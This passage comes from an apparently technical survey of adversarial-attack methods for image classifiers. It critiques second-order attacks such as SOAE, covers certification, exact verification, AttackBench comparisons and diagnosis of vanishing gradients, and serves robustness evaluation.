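The derivation also drops a minus sign. Setting the slope of the quadratic to zero gives $\delta = -H^{-1}g$, but both versions of the paper continue with $H^{-1}g$. The mistake helps on a ReLU network with cross-entropy, because the curvatures there are never negative, so the correct Newton step would lower the loss and the step without the minus sign raises it. That step still doesn't maximise the quadratic, and in the two-entry example it gained less than the gradient.

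Qian and colleagues claim to prove that SOAE is superior to PGD. Their theorem bounds the gap between the loss that SOAE reaches and the highest loss within the budget, but it assumes that SOAE maximises the quadratic, which the step $H^{-1}g$ generally does not do. The bound is also loose. Its first term is $2\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, twice the gain that a linear approximation predicts for the best step, so an attack that left the input unchanged could satisfy the bound on a nearly linear loss.

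### Testing SOAE against AutoAttack

The argument therefore depends on the experiments. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 under each attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. PGD ran for 20 steps. The column for Li's attack comes from a re-implementation by Qian and colleagues.

| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack | Li's attack | SOAE |
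|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 45.08% | 35.45% |
| STN | 52.34% | 38.00% | 48.15% | 37.98% |
| SCORPIO | 49.56% | 39.27% | 46.82% | 38.75% |
| SOAT | 54.72% | 45.98% | 47.73% | 49.27% |

TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training. STN trains on examples from Li's attack, and SOAT trains on examples from SOAE. SCORPIO and SOAR instead add second-order penalties to the training loss.

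SOAE is the strongest attack in four of the seven rows. Its lead over AutoAttack is 2.4 points on the PGD-trained network but 0.02 points on the STN network, or two images if the test used all 10,000. Li's attack beats AutoAttack only on the PGD-trained network, by 0.27 points.

The SOAR row matters more to anyone measuring robustness. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) proposed a penalty based on a second-order approximation of the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. Using SOAE alone, an evaluator would report a robust accuracy of 35.45% for the resulting network, but AutoAttack shows that the true figure is at most 19.66%. The gap is wider on the larger WideResNet, at 39.35% against 20.41%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this exception but write that SOAE beats all other attacks elsewhere on CIFAR-10, which is not true in the standard and SOAT rows of their table.

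SOAE did better on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where it lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained ResNet18 to 40.31%, compared with 48.66% under AutoAttack. It also led on the other three adversarially trained networks, by 2.8 to 7.2 points. The eight-point gap over AutoAttack would be remarkable if other researchers could reproduce it.

Something was probably wrong with the training or the input scaling in the MNIST experiments. The PGD-trained ResNet18 classified only 86.34% of unperturbed digits correctly, and 49.10% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 88.50% correctly under AutoAttack with a budget ten times as large. The undefended ResNet18 fell to 0.07% accuracy under a single FGSM step at 8/255, whereas the undefended maxout network of 2014 got about 10% of images right at 0.25. One row also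 appears to have been copied from one table to the other, because the SOAR-trained ResNet18 has exactly the same clean accuracy (87.95%) and PGD accuracy (56.06%) on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

### What an iteration of SOAE costs

Qian and colleagues emphasise that SOAE needs fewer than four iterations, while PGD needs seven or 20. But each PGD iteration takes one gradient, while each SOAE iteration takes one plus another for every Hessian-vector product. Qian and colleagues recommend a threshold between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, and their CIFAR-10 runs needed 65 and 117 products per iteration at those two values. Three iterations therefore take roughly 200 to 350 gradients, compared with 20 for the PGD attack in the table. For an ImageNet photograph, the same thresholds required 746 and 1,324 products per iteration, or about 2,200 to 4,000 gradients in three iterations. Qian and colleagues write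 that a single iteration takes only a little longer than one of a first-order method, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Attacking all of CIFAR-10 with SOAE took an hour longer than with AutoAttack on the same graphics card.

The number of products is surprisingly high. ResNets normally use ReLUs, and for a ten-class ReLU network every vector in the Krylov subspace lies in the range of the Hessian, which has at most nine dimensions. With exact products, GMRES should therefore finish after at most nine of them. The other 56 or more are likely due to error in the gradient differences. Qian and colleagues found that SOAE works best with $\eta$ below $10^{-5}$ and mostly fails at $10^{-2}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, a vector of length 1 has entries of about 0.018, so $\eta = 10^{-5}$ moves each pixel by about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. In the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use,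 neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The move is only about three times this spacing, so rounding can distort it considerably. Exact products from automatic differentiation would remove this error with a similar amount of computation.

A more convincing test would compare SOAE with a gradient attack using the same loss and the same number of gradient evaluations, on public networks whose robustness other groups have already measured. It would also include steps along random combinations of the logit gradients, to check whether the Hessian contributes anything beyond varied directions.

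### Proving that an attack has found the worst case

For smooth networks, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* that a bound on curvature can turn the attack into a convex problem, and that a simple check can then prove that a perturbation is the worst one within the budget.

Let $f(\delta)$ be the gap between the true class's logit and a rival's, which the attacker wants to make as small as possible within $\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho$. Suppose that the curvature of $f$ is never below $-K$, at any input and in any direction. The method adds a penalty with a multiplier $\eta$ and minimises the sum over all $\delta$, inside the ball or not:

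$$D(\eta) = \min_{\delta}\; f(\delta) + \frac{\eta}{2}\big(\|\delta\|_2^2 - \rho^2\big), \qquad \eta \ge K$$

The penalty adds curvature $\eta$ in every direction. When $\eta \ge K$, the sum of $f$ and the penalty has no negative curvature, so it is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum. Inside the ball the penalty is zero or negative, so $D(\eta)$ is never higher than the smallest gap in the ball. If the minimising $\delta$ lies exactly on the surface, the penalty is zero and $D(\eta)$ equals $f(\delta)$, so checking the length of $\delta$ is enough to prove that no perturbation in the budget can do better.

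For example, let $f(\delta) = 1 - 2\delta - \delta^2/2$ with a radius of 0.5. The curvature is −1 everywhere, so $K = 1$. The sum is smallest at $\delta = 2/(\eta - 1)$. With $\eta = 3$ the minimiser is 1, which is outside the ball, and $D$ is −0.375. With $\eta = 9$ the minimiser is 0.25, which is inside the ball, and $D$ is again −0.375. With $\eta = 5$ the minimiser is exactly 0.5, and $D$ and $f$ are both −0.125. This gap is negative, so the perturbation changes the label, and no other point in the ball has a smaller gap. For a radius of 0.4 the multiplier is 6 and the smallest gap is 0.12, which is positive, so no perturbation within that radius can change the label to the rival class.

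The result depends on a tight bound on the curvature. Suppose the curvature is still −1 but the attacker can only prove that it is at least −10. The smallest permitted multiplier is then 10, which gives $\delta = 0.22$, well inside the ball of radius 0.5. The gap at that point is 0.53, while $D$ is −0.47. The attacker learns only that the smallest gap is between −0.47 and 0.53, which doesn't settle whether an adversarial example exists.

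Singla and Feizi bound the curvature of a whole network by writing the Hessian of a logit as a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term contains the second derivative of the layer's activation function, so bounds on that derivative and on the weights limit the curvature everywhere. This doesn't work for ReLU networks, even though their logits have zero curvature within each linear piece, because their slopes can jump between pieces. For example, the slope of $-|\delta|$ drops from 1 to −1 at the origin, and the function remains non-convex whatever multiple of $\delta^2$ is added to it.

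On ordinary smooth networks the bounds are too loose to help, so Singla and Feizi also train networks with a penalty on curvature. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, the method found a provably optimal perturbation for 100% of inputs on these networks, compared with 0–5% on networks trained without the penalty. (They call this figure "attack success" in their table, but it counts proofs of optimality, not wrong labels.) The search takes up to $30 \times 20 = 600$ gradient steps per input. A radius of 0.5 is also small for MNIST, where the first L-BFGS attacks used $\ell_2$ perturbations of about 1.6 to 3.9. Because the method needs a smooth network whose curvature is already low, an evaluator can rarely apply it to someone else's classifier.

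### Nearly free curvature in adversarial training

Curvature can also set the step size along a direction that a gradient method has already chosen, which requires a single number instead of a matrix. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature this way in fast adversarial training, which creates each training example with one gradient step because running PGD for every batch is slow. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images.

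Teymourian and colleagues trace the collapse to steps of a fixed length. A network can learn to lower its loss at exactly that distance from each image and leave it high at shorter distances. In one overfitted network, trained at 8/255, FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Their remedy, SORA, adapts the step to the curvature along the sign of the gradient, $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$. If $g'$ is the gradient after a step of length $\alpha$, the quadratic approximation peaks at

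$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - s^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

The fraction in the denominator is the share of the original slope that remains after the step. If a step of 0.02 halves the slope, the peak is at 0.04. If the slope has not fallen, the loss is straight or curves upwards and the quadratic has no peak ahead, so SORA uses the largest step it allows, $2\varepsilon$. This rule avoids the sign error that can send Newton's method downhill where the loss curves upwards.

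The estimate adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients, the first to create the adversarial example and the second to update the weights. To avoid extra computation, SORA applies the step length from earlier batches to the next one, smooths it with a running average and fixes the numerator at 0.02. For each pixel value, it also draws a random step between zero and $\alpha^{*}$. The angle between the two gradients gives an early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one run, the angle began to widen around batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

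The benefit varies greatly between datasets. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, a network trained with SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with about 1.9% for two earlier fast methods, N-FGSM and AAER. Removing the adaptive step length lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, but removing the random draw barely changed it. On ImageNet-100, SORA's lead over AAER under AutoAttack was only 1.4 points, though its clean accuracy was nine points higher. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step length for all but a few early batches, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect.

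## Choosing an optimiser: quality of result against cost

The comparisons in the last three sections rarely show which optimiser is better, because the attacks also differ in loss, settings and amount of computation. To choose between optimisers, an evaluator needs tests that change only the optimiser, and a way to tell how far each result is from the best possible one.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

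A fair comparison of two optimisers uses the same model, inputs, norm, loss and number of restarts, and treats failures consistently. Suppose attacks A and B both break the same nine of ten images at distance 1, but only B breaks the tenth, at distance 3. Averaging over successes alone gives 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B looks worse even though it broke more images. Counting each failure as an infinite distance and comparing full curves of robust accuracy against distance avoids this.

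Attacks being compared should also have the same goal. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM is designed for speed, so its large perturbations don't show that it works badly for that purpose.

Computation is harder to equalise. Papers often count iterations, but one iteration of a second-order method can require dozens of gradient evaluations. Forward and backward passes through the network are a better unit, because they account for most of the running time and their number doesn't depend on the hardware. The table compares three hypothetical attacks that reach the same distance, counting two passes for each gradient or Hessian-vector product.

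| Attack | Iterations | Gradients or equivalent per iteration | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Quasi-Newton | 50 | 1.2 (line search) | 120 |
| Second-order | 5 | 31 (30 Hessian-vector products) | 310 |

The second-order attack needs the fewest iterations but the most passes through the network. SOAE likewise ran for few iterations but computed hundreds of gradients.

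Running time affects the cost of computing, but it depends heavily on the code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) timed two implementations of APGD that gave almost equally good results on the same CIFAR-10 network in $\ell_2$. One took 709 seconds with 1,850 passes per image, and the other took 277 seconds with 1,990 passes.

If one attack uses fewer passes than another, it should get extra steps or restarts to make up the difference. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), for example, gives its baseline PGD attacks five random starts so that they use as many evaluations as the proposed attacks.

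### Finding the true minimum distance

For a small ReLU network, a solver can find the nearest adversarial example and prove that no nearer one exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the network with linear constraints and a set of switches that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input $v$ and output $h = \max(v, 0)$, and that $v$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. One switch $a$ captures the kink:

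$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge v, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le v - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 3$, setting $a = 0$ forces $h$ to be 0 and $v$ to lie between −2 and 0. Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = v$, with both between 0 and 3. Together, the two settings reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The solver then minimises the distance to the original image, subject to these constraints and to the label being wrong. It fixes some switches and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, this gives a linear programme, which is easy to solve. Its minimum is never larger than the true minimum for those fixed switches, so if it exceeds the distance of a known adversarial example, the solver can discard every combination that shares them. When no combinations remain, the nearest adversarial example found so far is the nearest that exists.

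The running time depends mainly on how many ReLUs need a switch. A ReLU needs none if its input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the allowed perturbations. Tjeng and colleagues verified a network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which only about 312 per image needed a switch. Two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, but trained differently, took an average of 3.5 and 136 seconds per image, because 121 ReLUs needed a switch in one and 546 in the other.

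These solvers generally don't scale to large networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes the same trade-off between approximate bounds, which need little computation, and complete verification, which needs more.

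Where exact solving works, it reveals how much a gradient attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with the true error rate on four MNIST networks of one architecture, trained to resist different $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

| Budget | Error without an attack | Error found by PGD | True error within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
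| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At a budget of 0.4, PGD alone would give a robust accuracy of 60.8%, while the true value is 51.0%. PGD was far more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. These networks were trained with a method that makes verification easier, so the size of the gap may differ on other networks. On a small network trained with PGD examples, at a budget of 0.1, PGD found an error of 9.03%, while the true figure was 9.74%.

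### How close the attacks come

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, another exact solver, to test the Carlini–Wagner attack. Reluplex determines whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, and a binary search over distances finds the minimum to within 0.001. The network had three layers of 24 hidden units, and each test used ten MNIST digits, with nine target classes per digit.

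In $\ell_\infty$, the attack's perturbations were on average within 11.6% of the minimum, both on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one. But only 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network finished before the time limit, compared with 81 on the adversarially trained network. Those 38 were probably the easier ones, because the attack's average distance was 0.042 on them and 0.063 on all 90.

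In many individual cases, the true minimum distortion was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to local minima. Gradient descent found the true nearest adversarial example when they first moved the image a small step towards it, but small random steps did not help much. Using curvature information would probably not have helped much either, because it speeds up convergence to a minimum, and these searches were converging to the wrong one.

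*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) includes L-BFGS in a similar comparison and proposes an attack that directly uses the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Within one piece, finding the nearest adversarial example in $\ell_2$ is a convex quadratic programme, which a standard solver can solve exactly. A network has far too many pieces to check them all, so the attack picks random points near the original image and near the best adversarial examples found so far, and solves the programme on the piece containing each point. It starts from DeepFool's answer and checks at most 1,531 pieces per image.

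The comparison used the first 50 MNIST test images and two very small networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with layers of 50 and 15. The table gives the size of each attack's perturbation divided by the true minimum, so 1 is the best possible value.

| Attack | One hidden layer, average | One hidden layer, worst | Two hidden layers, average | Two hidden layers, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
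| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| Linear regions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

L-BFGS was the worst attack on one network but beat both Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool on the other. These results aren't enough to rank the three attacks, because they cover 50 images and the attacks had no common limit on computation. The average can be close to 1 even when some errors are large. Even in the best case for L-BFGS, one image's perturbation was 35% too large, and about 30% of the images had a significant gap.

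The linear-region attack found the exact minimum for every image in about two seconds or less, while the exact solver needed over 1,000 seconds per image in Croce and Hein's own implementation. The attack was less dependable on larger networks, where no exact answer was available. On 16 of 18 networks with up to ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, its average improvement over Carlini–Wagner was between 1.3% and 9.0%. But on one image, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was only 27% as large. On one network, Croce and Hein reran their attack six times on each of the 79 images where Carlini–Wagner had been more than 5% better. It then beat Carlini–Wagner on 24 of them, so its first answers had often been far from the minimum.

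Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image reduces such errors. Marro and Lombardi pooled random noise with six attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and compared the pool's distances with exact $\ell_\infty$ distances on about 4,500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The pool's distances were on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, the averages were 4.7% and 2.0%. Dropping the noise and the one-step attack barely changed how well the pool's distances predicted the exact ones, and the choice of attacks mattered more than their number. The networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the averages exclude the 12% to 16% of images for which the exact solver did not reach a proven minimum.

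### AttackBench: many attacks under one limit

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the best result that any attack found, because exact answers are not available for networks of practical size. The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original authors' code. All of them ran on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 also ran on four ImageNet models. Most of the models have defences.

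The benchmark allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. After that, the benchmark returns only zero gradients. It also records the best adversarial example from the whole run, because some implementations return the last one. An attack that needs a fixed perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ runs ten times with different values to find the smallest that works, and all ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

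The benchmark's measure, optimality, compares two curves of robust accuracy over $\varepsilon$. One comes from the attack and the other from the best result for each image. If $A$ is the area under the attack's curve, $A^{*}$ the area under the best curve, $\rho$ the accuracy without an attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

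The area under a curve equals the average distance of the adversarial examples found, with every distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the best known distances for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so $\varepsilon_0 = 0.4$, and an attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The best known distances are below 0.4 by 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which total 0.5. The attack's distances, with 0.5 counted as 0.4, are below 0.4 by 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which total 0.4. The attack's optimality is therefore 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

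One very robust image can give every attack a high score. If a fourth image breaks at 4.0 under both, $\varepsilon_0$ rises to 4.0 and the same attack scores 98%. A score of 98% on one model may therefore correspond to larger errors than a score of 90% on another.

The table gives the leading attacks by average optimality over the models of each dataset:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
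|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for $\ell_1$, 90.9% | APGD for $\ell_1$ |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD |

DDN is an $\ell_2$ attack that adapts its budget at each step, as FMN does. PDPGD adjusts the weight between distance and loss while it runs, instead of repeating the search for each weight. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

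All the top-ranked attacks are gradient methods. Nearly all of them normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none uses a fixed step size. Only a few use momentum or Adam.

AttackBench has no L-BFGS attack, so it can't show whether using curvature would give better results. It does include the trust-region attack of Yao and colleagues, whose radius rule works with or without a Hessian. That attack did well for the small amount of computation it used. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in $\ell_\infty$, it reached 85% optimality with 24 passes, while targeted APGD reached 99.5% with 1,366. But in $\ell_2$ on a strongly defended network, it succeeded on only about 38% of images. The 2,000-pass limit put the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage, since its usual settings need many times more.

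### The same attack in different code

Differences between implementations of one attack were often larger than differences between attacks. APGD scored 90.9% in $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% with the version in the ART library. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so the attack used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in $\ell_\infty$, APGD scored 39.1% with the original code and 97% with the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used a loss built from differences between logits.

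On several models, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was 5.2%, which is about the network's error rate without an attack. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the TorchAttacks version matched the original code, so the fault was probably in how it handled batches. Checking the number of passes would reveal this kind of failure immediately.

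The published score for that failed run is also suspicious. An attack that almost never succeeds should have an optimality near zero, but the table lists 66% for this one, above the 56% for FGSM, which succeeded on 99.8% of images. Several other attacks with very low success rates have similarly high scores. The rankings are therefore reliable only for attacks that succeed on nearly every image.

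An average over models can also hide a near-complete failure on one of them. AdvLib's implementation of FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, had an $\ell_\infty$ optimality between 96% and 99% on four of the five CIFAR-10 models, but 0.6% on the fifth, whose defence obscures its gradients.

### Separating the loss from the optimiser

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the L-BFGS attack, iterated sign steps and the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50. They replaced all three optimisers with the same update, which adds a multiple of a direction to the image at each step, so the attacks differed only in that direction: the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for L-BFGS, the sign of that gradient for the iterated sign attack, and a combination of the logit gradients of the target class and its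 strongest rival for Carlini–Wagner. For comparison, they also tested the gradient of the target logit alone.

The table shows the average number of iterations, over 1,000 images, before an image changed to the target class. One experiment used the same multiplier for every direction, and the other gave every step the same total size, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all entries.

| Direction | Same multiplier | Same total size |
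|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Target and rival logits | 126 | 95 |

The sign step went from fastest to slowest. With the same multiplier, it changes the input much more than the other steps do, because each of its entries is 1 or −1 while most gradient entries are tiny. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that its reputation for speed is a misconception.

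However, giving steps the same total size means comparing them at equal $\ell_1$ length, which puts the sign step at a disadvantage. On the linear classifier with slopes of size 3 and 4, a step of $\ell_1$ length 1 lowers the margin by 3.57 along the gradient and by 3.5 along its sign. For a step of $\ell_\infty$ length 1, the figures are 6.25 and 7. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the sign step is a poor choice for an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

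While the network is confident in the original class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost the same as the gradient of the margin between that class and the target. The gap between 55 and 95 iterations must therefore arise later in the run or come from the weights given to the two logits. Once the network is confident in the target class, the cross-entropy gradient fades to nearly zero but the logit gradients do not, so logit losses are the better choice when the attacker wants the network to be confident in the wrong class.

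The choice of loss hardly affected the running time. All four directions took between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds for 250 iterations. The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because it searches at length for the smallest perturbation. Since the L-BFGS update never ran, the study provides no evidence for or against using curvature.

### What evaluators run now

*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. None of AutoAttack's four attacks is a quasi-Newton or second-order method. The organisers also welcome results from adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack flags that it may have overestimated robustness. AutoAttack is still commonly used. For example, Teymourian and colleagues used it in 2026 to evaluate SORA.

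*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack reduces nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. Using weaker attacks is a poor solution, since some of the remaining differences between models may arise because the attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. Using a smaller perturbation budget, or measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example, would separate the models without this problem.

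*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack on different grounds, reporting that simple detectors can recognise its images almost perfectly at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. Easy detection matters for a system that has a detector, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the attack's objective.

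### A decision procedure

For most image classifiers, the norm and the goal determine which method to try first:

| Norm | Robust accuracy at one budget | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | AutoAttack | Targeted APGD over several budgets, then FMN |
| $\ell_2$ | AutoAttack | DDN, then APGD over several budgets |
| $\ell_1$ | APGD for $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, then APGD for $\ell_1$ |
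| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, counting results within the budget | σ-zero, then FMN |

If computation is very limited, DeepFool gives a rough distance in a few steps, but it is not strong enough for a final measurement. After the first run, the evaluator can decide where to spend further passes:

1. Check that the attack works. With an unlimited budget it should break every image, and the number of passes should match the settings.
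2. Double the number of steps on a few hundred images. If robust accuracy or the median distance still improves noticeably, keep adding steps.
3. Once extra steps stop helping, run the attack from several random starts and towards several target classes. If different runs break different images, more restarts are worth their cost.
4. If all the runs agree, change the loss or add an attack of a different kind. Agreement doesn't prove that the search has found the minimum, since random starts barely helped Carlini and colleagues where the true minimum was 30% to 40% smaller.
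5. Try a method that uses curvature if the objective is smooth, the search has few variables, or the result must be very precise.

Smoothness matters because a ReLU network's margin has no curvature between its kinks. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, or a small network of sigmoid units, gives a curvature method much more information to use. The number of variables determines how much computation that information requires. For a detector with 20 continuous features, the full Hessian takes about 20 Hessian-vector products and has only 400 entries, so BFGS or a safeguarded Newton method is practical. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full Hessian would take 3,072 products, more than the whole AttackBench allowance. The LP-BFGS experiments fit this pattern, because with the same loss BFGS beat Adam only when very few input entries could change.

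When a precise result is needed, methods that use curvature help mainly in the weighted form with a small weight on distance, where gradient descent converges slowly. If the classifier is a ReLU network small enough for an exact solver, it is better to run a fast gradient attack and then the solver. Carlini and colleagues started Reluplex from the Carlini–Wagner result because a close first example leaves the solver a smaller range of distances to search.

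## When the gradient vanishes or misleads: finding the cause and repairing it

Gradient, quasi-Newton and second-order methods rely on derivatives of a score, so they fail when those derivatives are zero or point the wrong way. Taking more steps doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero, and second-order methods don't help where the score is flat, because the Hessian is zero there too. The evaluator first has to find out what is wrong with the gradient.

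A few measurements narrow down the cause. If the gradient of the loss is zero but the gradients of the logits are not, the output has saturated. If the logits' gradients are also zero, the classifier probably contains a discrete step such as rounding. If two runs on the same input give different gradients, the classifier is randomised. If a tiny change to the input completely changes the gradient, the score is a rough function of the input.

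| Cause | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated output | Very confident outputs, loss gradient near zero | Use the logits, or a loss that ignores their scale |
| Kink | The search swings back and forth | Shorten the steps, keep the best point, or smooth the kink |
| Rounding or another discrete step | Gradient exactly zero, or an error message | Substitute a smooth function on the backward pass |
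| Randomness | Gradients differ between runs | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Rough score | Gradients at neighbouring points disagree | Average over neighbouring points |
| Narrow score surface | The score falls but the label stays the same | Change the objective |
| Long loop inside the classifier | Gradients extremely small or large | Search over a different variable |

### Saturated outputs

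Suppose a two-class detector turns its logit $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

At $z = 20$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic it is usually exactly zero for any logit above about 17, because numbers just below 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so $p$ rounds to 1 and $1-p$ becomes 0. The gradient of the logit, $\nabla z$, is unaffected. A sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a factor of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ would not change it, but the sign of zero is zero and the pixels don't move.

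With several classes, the cross-entropy gradient is $(p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$. If the true class is "cat" and the cat, dog and bus logits are 40, 20 and 10, the probability of "cat" rounds to 1 and the first term disappears. The remaining gradient is tiny and contains information only about how to raise the other logits, not how to lower the cat logit. Once the gap between the largest logit and the next exceeds about 104, the other probabilities also round to zero, and so does the whole gradient.

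A targeted search is less prone to vanishing gradients. When the network is confident in another class, the gradient of $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class, stays large as long as the software computes the logarithm and the softmax together.

Defensive distillation, the training method that cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%, worked mainly by saturation. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, during training and removes the division afterwards, so the network learns larger logits to offset the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average with $T = 100$, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The gradients rounded to zero, and L-BFGS stopped without making progress.

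Either dividing the logits by $T$ again or using an objective built from logits made L-BFGS work. FGSM still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own attack broke every distilled network but needed larger perturbations, with the average $\ell_2$ distance rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call the benefit of distillation marginal, which is fair for MNIST but less so for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled.

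### Seven objectives compared

The choice of objective can cause the same problem on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives for reaching a target class $t$, three built from probabilities, two from logarithms of probabilities and two from logits. The table gives the results for randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, with pixels kept in range by either the hyperbolic tangent or projection. Here $(a)^+$ means $\max(a, 0)$, and softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of it.

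| Objective | Success, tanh | Average $\ell_2$, tanh | Success, projection | Average $\ell_2$, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 4.11 |
| $f_2$: $(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 | 74% | 15.06 |
| $f_3$: softplus of the same difference | 44% | 3.47 | 74% | 15.84 |
| $f_4$: $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 | 71% | 7.60 |
| $f_5$: logarithm of $p_t$ | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 3.47 |
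| $f_6$: $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 3.41 |
| $f_7$: softplus of the same difference | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 3.43 |

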